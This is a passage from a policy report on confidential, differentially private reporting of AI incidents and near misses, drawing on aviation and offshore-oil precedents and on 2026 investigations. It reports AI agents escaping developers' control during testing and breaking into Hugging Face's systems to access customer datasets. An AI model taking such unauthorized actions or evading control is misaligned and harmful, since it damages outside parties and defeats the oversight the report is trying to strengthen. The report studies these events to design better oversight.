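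Signed commitments prevent a developer from changing its records without being noticed. At the end of each quarter, the developer computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of its incident records, signs it and sends it to the custodian. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the records, but any later change to them would produce a different fingerprint, which an auditor would notice. The developer has to include a secret random value when it computes the fingerprint. Otherwise, if the record were just a count from 0 to 20, anyone who saw the fingerprint could compute all 21 possibilities and find the match.

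Commitments take little computation, but the developer has to keep the original records for as long as an auditor might ask for them. During that time, a hacker or a court could obtain the records. A commitment also doesn't show that the records were complete when the developer signed them.

Cryptographic proofs can prevent two other kinds of cheating. In secure aggregation, a developer could enter −50 to lower the total. A range proof can prevent this by showing that the hidden number is between 0 and the cap, without revealing it. A developer with 20 near misses could also cancel them out by choosing −20 as its "random" noise. To prevent this, the developer can commit to a secret random number before the custodian publishes another one. It must then prove that it calculated its noise from both numbers. Neither side can choose the noise, and the custodian never learns it.

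These proofs require more expertise than the other options, because specialists have to build the system and few other people can check it. They also don't show that the count is true. A developer with 20 near misses could enter 5, add its noise correctly and pass every test. Proofs are therefore a useful addition to audits but can't replace them.

Automatic counting might reduce mistakes and omissions. Reynolds and colleagues suggest it for some of SCRAM's data, and Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues designed a system that takes counts from software many organizations already use to record cyber threats. AI developers would first need a common format for near misses, and someone would have to check that the software flagged the right events.

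### Exact reports for serious events, noisy totals for near misses

In a two-tier design, the regulator would get exact, named reports of serious events, as the state laws already require. It would get only noisy statistics about near misses, either from an independent custodian or through secure aggregation.

Serious events are too rare for noisy totals to be very useful. Near misses are more common, and for most of them a regulator may not need to know which developer was involved. Developers may also record near misses more freely if the regulator can't use the reports against them. The state laws require almost no near-miss reports, so even a rough total would give regulators new information.

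The main weakness is the line between the tiers. If that line followed California's current definition, the Hugging Face intrusion would fall into the lower tier, and the regulator would see one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 only as one count in a noisy total. Developers would also have a reason to classify doubtful cases as near misses. The noise would hide a misclassified event, so only an audit could find it.

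The regulator would also lose the ability to spot trouble at one company. The cap would hide a surge like A's jump from 20 near misses to 60, the noise could hide even an industry-wide doubling, and the regulator would have no exact records to check. Near misses are valuable partly because they can give warning before anyone is hurt, and this design would weaken that warning.

Two changes would make the design safer. The law could define the upper tier by what happened instead of the harm that followed, so any unauthorized access to an outside system would require an exact report. It could also require a developer to file exact reports once its near misses reached a fixed number, such as 40 in a quarter. The regulator would then see A's surge to 60. Developers would know about this exception in advance, although some might be tempted to stop counting at 39.

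An independent custodian would be better than secure aggregation for the lower tier, at least with about ten developers. It would need slightly less noise, and it could read the descriptions of near misses and warn the industry about a shared flaw. But it would also create another file that someone could steal or subpoena.

A regulator that can already require exact near-miss reports would be worse off with the two-tier design, because it could instead collect the exact reports and add noise only to what it publishes. The design makes more sense where the law doesn't cover near misses and developers would otherwise report nothing.

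## Would developers accept a formal guarantee in place of a trusted custodian?

New York and Illinois fine large developers that fail to report a critical safety incident, so those reports should arrive whether or not developers trust the recipient. But almost no law requires reports of near misses, so a custodian will get them only if developers think reporting is safe. No known study has surveyed AI developers about whether differential privacy would reassure them. The evidence comes instead from their public statements, their dealings with investigators in 2026, and other industries that collect near misses.

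### What developers say they fear

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), companies share less useful safety information when they fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Adding noise to published totals helps mainly with the second of these:

| Fear | How noise helps | What it doesn't prevent |
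| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive disadvantage | Limits what rivals, customers and investors can learn from the totals | Outsiders can learn about incidents from the news or from the organizations affected |
| Regulatory penalty | Limits what a regulator can learn if it sees only the totals | A regulator may receive the reports anyway, or demand them |
| Legal liability | Makes the totals weak evidence against any one developer | A court can order the custodian or the developer to hand over records |

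Suppose a plaintiff thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer lost control of a model last year. With developer-level protection at epsilon 1, the published total can raise that estimate to at most 54%. This is just over the "more likely than not" standard in American civil cases, but a court would want evidence about a particular event, which the plaintiff's lawyers would be more likely to get by requesting the incident reports.

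The Forum's members already share information with each other without adding noise. In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement that covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks

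Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The members address the fear of competition by restricting how rivals use the information, whereas differential privacy limits what they can learn from it. Noise wouldn't suit this exchange, because a company can't fix a vulnerability from a deliberately inaccurate description.

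The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gives no figures. In slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, it also said it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. The exchange is good evidence that competitors will share technical findings under a contract, but weaker evidence that they would share counts of their own failures, which are more embarrassing and less useful to the recipient.

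The Forum argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, and that taking part in such a channel should not trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It warns that companies will otherwise "rationally limit what they share". This is plausible, but it also suits the Forum's members, who would have fewer mandatory reports to file.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing nine safety-critical industries. It finds that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. Companies may not report voluntarily to an agency that can fine them. The paper suggests separate systems for the two purposes.

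### The subpoenas of 2026

A few months after the Forum's brief, investigators began demanding the kind of records that a near-miss exchange would collect. OpenAI received a subpoena on September 30 in California's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

Two weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, said the investigation could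 lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

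No court has ruled on these claims, and OpenAI disputes their account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and published detailed technical and independent reports. The spokesperson added that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

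If an exchange had published a noisy total that included OpenAI's incidents, the state could still have obtained the figure of more than 80 from OpenAI and put it in a public court filing without breaking the exchange's privacy guarantee. Secure aggregation wouldn't have prevented this either. It removes the need for a custodian's file, but California and the FTC sent their demands directly to the developers, which still have their own logs.

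However, a custodian's file would create some extra legal risk. It would contain plain descriptions of near misses and each developer's own judgment that an event could have caused harm. A litigant might find these more useful than millions of lines of logs, and some would not exist if the developer had never reported.

The fines may be a small part of that risk. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost far more.

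Under the state laws, officials who can sue developers can see incident reports. Illinois sends every report of a critical safety incident to its Attorney General, and California's law lets its Attorney General pass reports on to other agencies. Developers may therefore worry that a report will help start a case against them, and adding noise to the yearly totals doesn't prevent that.

Developers also try to control what independent safety experts see. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over allegations that they had shared confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for two groups reviewing the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, so the case doesn't show that it opposes outside review. But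 a custodian seeking detailed near-miss reports would ask for similar material.

### How aviation gets 100,000 reports a year

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* begins its history with a United Airlines near miss in October 1974. United shared the details only within the company. Two months later, TWA Flight 514 crashed in an accident that the United incident had foreshadowed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in May 1975, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in April 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA had recognized that people in aviation would hesitate to trust a program run by the agency that could punish them. NASA had the technical knowledge but no power over pilots' licenses.

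NASA handles a report in these steps:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning without names to whoever is able to fix it.
2. The analysts combine reports about the same event, and may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which has the reporter's name and address, to the reporter as proof of filing. It removes all other identifying details.
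4. Reports that the analysts select for detailed study go into a public database without names, and NASA destroys the originals, including electronic copies.

The FAA may not ask NASA for information that could identify anyone involved, and NASA may not provide it.

Reporters also get something in return. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot meets four conditions:

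- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction, and he flew into restricted airspace he thought he had permission to enter. He reported the mistake because NASA would protect his identity and had no interest in blaming him, and filing gave him limited immunity.

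NASA received about 400 reports a month in the program's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, for a total of more than 2 million by the end of that year. The yearly count fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic cut air travel. More flying and easier online forms probably explain some of the growth, but people who expected punishment would be unlikely to send so many reports.

Much of the system's value comes from the details of individual reports. NASA has issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could misread in bad weather. The airport could not have identified that marking from a count of reports, with or without added noise.

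Removing names would protect AI developers less well than it protects pilots. A report about misheard radio instructions could come from thousands of people, while a report about hundreds of agents attacking a site that hosts AI models could come from very few companies. An exchange for AI near misses might have to remove so much detail that the reports would be of little use.

Destroying the originals would help more, because a court can't obtain a file that no longer exists. The custodian needs company names to apply a cap, but it could count each quarter's reports, add the noise, and then delete the names on a fixed schedule. It could then no longer investigate a developer's history or correct an old total. It would need to set the schedule in advance, because it generally couldn't delete records that a court had already demanded.

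Immunity would be the hardest part to copy. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer it to AI companies after the containment failures of 2026. Flores also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft do even when nobody files a report, while the public learned about the AI cases only when the companies disclosed them.

The second point is only partly right for incidents, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. According to Duball, OpenAI has also notified 100 outside entities about its models' activity. Any of them could disclose this publicly. But a near miss that stays inside a developer's network has no outside witness. Wildlife collisions with aircraft show how much outside witnesses can help. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91%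 of those involving commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems, where at least ten other sources supplement the main one.

### Offshore oil had a strong secrecy law and still lost its volunteers

SafeOCS, the U.S. reporting program for offshore oil and gas, is a closer match for AI because companies file the reports. The industry's regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, pays for the program, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which is in a different department, runs it and keeps the records. MarineLink's *Maritime Accidents & Confidential near-miss Reporting* compares this arrangement to the one between the FAA and NASA.

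A federal law on statistical confidentiality, known as CIPSEA, protects the reports. Collia and Pittman (2018), in *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data (ISD) Program*, describe its effects:

- Only the statistics bureau may see the raw reports.
- An employee or agent who releases identifiable data commits a felony, with a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison.
- Nobody can obtain the reports through a subpoena or a public records request.
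- The government can't use the reports for enforcement.

The regulator gets the published statistics at the same time as everyone else, with no advance copy.

CIPSEA protects the raw file from courts and regulators, which differential privacy does not do. But it protects only the reports that companies submit, and Collia and Pittman mention no protection for a company's own records of the same events. A similar law for AI would not have stopped the FTC from demanding Anthropic's files.

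The published tables need separate protection. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *About SafeOCS* states that the program publishes reports on patterns, trends and contributing factors. A disclosure review board checks them first, and Collia and Pittman don't mention adding noise. If only a few companies contribute to a table, one of them could subtract its own figures from an exact total to estimate the others' figures, and a penalty for leaking the file wouldn't prevent that. A custodian of AI near misses could use a law like CIPSEA to protect the file and differential privacy to protect the tables.

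The offshore program also shows that legal protection may not be enough to sustain voluntary reporting. SafeOCS began in May 2015 as a voluntary program in which employees and companies could report near misses. The law made leaks a felony and kept the reports out of court, but by July 2018, according to Collia and Pittman, only companies were reporting, and only the events that regulations required.

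This defeated much of the program's original purpose, because many near misses are too minor for mandatory reporting, as the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement notes. Collia and Pittman don't explain why the reports stopped. Companies may not have trusted the law, or may have seen no benefit in the extra paperwork.

The statistics bureau then took a more personal approach and recruited nine companies for a pilot: six offshore operators, two drilling companies and one service company. They were to share near misses and other events from 2014 to 2017. Each company would sign its own agreement, which set out what it would send and what analysis of its own data it expected. The bureau added nondisclosure agreements and secure rooms.

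The nine companies also helped choose which data to collect and could comment on the draft report before its release. The fields included causes, corrective actions and how severe an event could have been, far more than the four fields in California's report. SafeOCS still has a voluntary near-miss program, alongside two mandatory ones for equipment failures.

The pilot had nine companies, about as many as the frontier AI industry, so it is probably the best precedent for an exchange. The participants relied on contracts, a say in the design and a secrecy law, CIPSEA. That law applies to federal statistics, so neither Cal OES nor a private exchange such as SAFE could offer its protection unless Congress or a federal statistical agency were involved.

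### Does differential privacy make people more willing to share?

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) tested this question on members of the public in *"I need a better description"*, a survey of 2,424 people about hypothetical requests for sensitive information. Respondents cared about the kinds of leaks that differential privacy limits, and were more willing to share when those leaks were less likely. But organizations' descriptions of differential privacy created inconsistent expectations, some of which were wrong for the system in question.

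*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments about a health app. Participants understood differential privacy better when its description explained the consequences rather than the definition or process. Given such descriptions, they were more willing to share data under the local model than under the central model. This suggests that people who understand the difference prefer not to rely on a custodian.

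*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to explain epsilon in a survey of 963 people. The two explanations that gave the odds of someone learning a respondent's answer worked better than the third, which showed examples of what the system might publish. Respondents who were told about epsilon were more willing to share data than those who got a standard explanation without it, and their willingness fell as the protection became weaker.

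All three studies tested individuals responding to imaginary requests, where a wrong decision had no consequences for them. A developer's lawyers would read the contract, ask who could subpoena the file, and check whether epsilon covered one incident or the whole company. They would also consider what happened to other companies that reported. The studies therefore give some reason to state epsilon as odds when explaining a scheme to developers, but they don't show how many would join.

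Earlier projects that combined companies' data don't show that noise is necessary. The employers in the Boston wage study and the firms in SCRAM accepted secure aggregation, and accounts of those projects don't mention adding noise to the results. Their participation suggests that many companies care more about who sees their exact figures than about what others could infer from a total. But those totals covered wages and past losses from cyberattacks, and a count of models that escaped control may be more sensitive.

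### Is joining almost free when epsilon is small?

There is also a mathematical argument for taking part. Suppose a developer is afraid of losing a customer who reads the published statistics. Differential privacy limits how much the developer's data can change the chance of any published result, so it also limits the change in the chance of anything people do because of that result:

chance of the loss if the developer joins ≤ e^ε × chance of the loss if it stays out

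The chance isn't zero if the developer stays out, because other developers' figures could still alarm the customer. *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) expresses this limit in money. If the expected cost of staying out is E, joining adds at most (e^ε − 1) × E.

Suppose that a developer that stayed out would have a 2% chance of losing a $500 million contract, for an expected cost of $10 million. These figures are invented:

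| Epsilon | Highest chance of losing the contract | Highest expected cost | Most that joining can add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | $11 million | $1 million |
| 1 | 5.4% | $27 million | $17 million |
| 3 | 40% | $201 million | $191 million |
| 10 | almost 100% | $500 million | $490 million |

At epsilon 0.1, the argument works well. The limit holds however customers interpret the figures, so the developer doesn't have to predict their reaction. At epsilon 3, the limit is too weak to reassure a finance department. The actual cost could be much lower than the limit, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

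With ten developers, however, epsilon 0.1 adds too much noise for the statistics to be useful. At epsilon 1, joining could cost up to $17 million, and the noise would still be 28% of the near-miss total in the earlier example. No epsilon both makes joining nearly free and gives an accurate total for an industry this small. Counting how many developers had at least one event needs less noise, but at epsilon 0.1 the noise's standard deviation would be about 14, more than the number of developers.

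The guarantee also weakens with each report. Forty quarterly reports at epsilon 0.1 add up to an epsilon of 4 over ten years, which allows the chance of a loss to rise by a factor of up to 55. A developer's lawyers would want to know the limit on epsilon for the whole program before agreeing to the first report.

The argument also assumes that the statistics will exist whether or not the developer joins. If ten developers are deciding together whether to create an exchange, the alternative is no statistics. A high total could persuade lawmakers to pass a stricter law that costs all ten money. Under group privacy, an epsilon of 1 for each developer becomes 10 for the whole group, which puts almost no limit on that risk. An industry group could therefore have good reason to oppose creating an exchange even if each company had little reason to stay out of an existing one.

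Developers need a reason to join, even if joining would do them almost no harm. If one company's data barely changes the results, that company can stay out and still benefit from statistics about everyone else. Pilots get immunity in return for reporting, and members of the Forum's exchange get useful information from each other. An AI exchange would probably need to offer something similar, such as early warnings that only members receive.

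The price formula leaves out the risk that someone obtains the raw file. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone obtains the custodian's records and the developer loses the $500 million contract as a result. The expected cost is $25 million, more than 20 times the maximum expected cost that the published statistics could add at epsilon 0.1. A law that reduced this chance from 5% to 1% would save $20 million. Lowering epsilon from 1 to 0.1 would save at most $16 million and would make the statistics ten times noisier.

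The chance that the file would be seized is unknown, but the subpoenas of 2026 make it hard to treat as negligible. Developers would therefore have good reason to ask about legal protection for the file before they negotiate over epsilon. If a custodian could offer either legal protection or a formal privacy guarantee, but not both, legal protection would probably attract more near-miss reports.

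### A guarantee could become an excuse

A scheme that developers like could still be bad for the public. Accascina warns that organizations may come to treat reputational damage or commercial inconvenience as a threat to public safety. He notes that no public body would have NASA's role in the proposal for SAFE. He wants reports to stay confidential but lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that can be reviewed. A company could correct mistakes and point out specific dangers, but it should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

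A mathematical guarantee could make secrecy look more principled than it is. Suppose a developer had more than 80 losses of control and disclosed 27, as California alleges of OpenAI. If the custodian capped each developer's count at 100, the noise in the industry total at epsilon 1 would have a standard deviation of 141. Readers could not tell from the total whether the developer had reported 27 incidents or 80. The developer could cite the official statistics as proof of openness and say that confidentiality prevented it from discussing its own record.

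A developer would be misusing the guarantee if it cited differential privacy as a reason to hide incidents from the people they affect. The guarantee limits only what the custodian publishes, and a developer can always disclose its own incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. The owners of those datasets needed to know what the agents had accessed, and a noisy count of intrusions would not have helped them.

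Publishing without differential privacy may be even less open, though. California's law already requires Cal OES to leave sensitive information out of its yearly report. If officials decide case by case what to omit, readers may not know what is missing or why. With differential privacy, the custodian can publish epsilon, the cap and the margin of error, so readers can see how much information the method removes. A developer would also find it harder to lobby for the removal of one embarrassing row.

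This advantage depends on the custodian describing the guarantee accurately. A developer could mistake incident-level protection for protection of its whole record, and lawmakers could mistake noise for a trend. The custodian should therefore state, in terms of odds, what the figures could reveal about a developer's whole record, alongside the smallest change in the total that readers could reliably detect.

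Lawmakers could also specify in the statute that the guarantee covers only the published near-miss statistics and does not excuse a developer from notifying victims, answering a lawful investigation or filing exact reports of serious incidents. Some developers might then report fewer near misses, because investigators could still demand their internal records. Broader confidentiality would probably bring in more reports, but it could also hide a future figure like OpenAI's 80 from the public.
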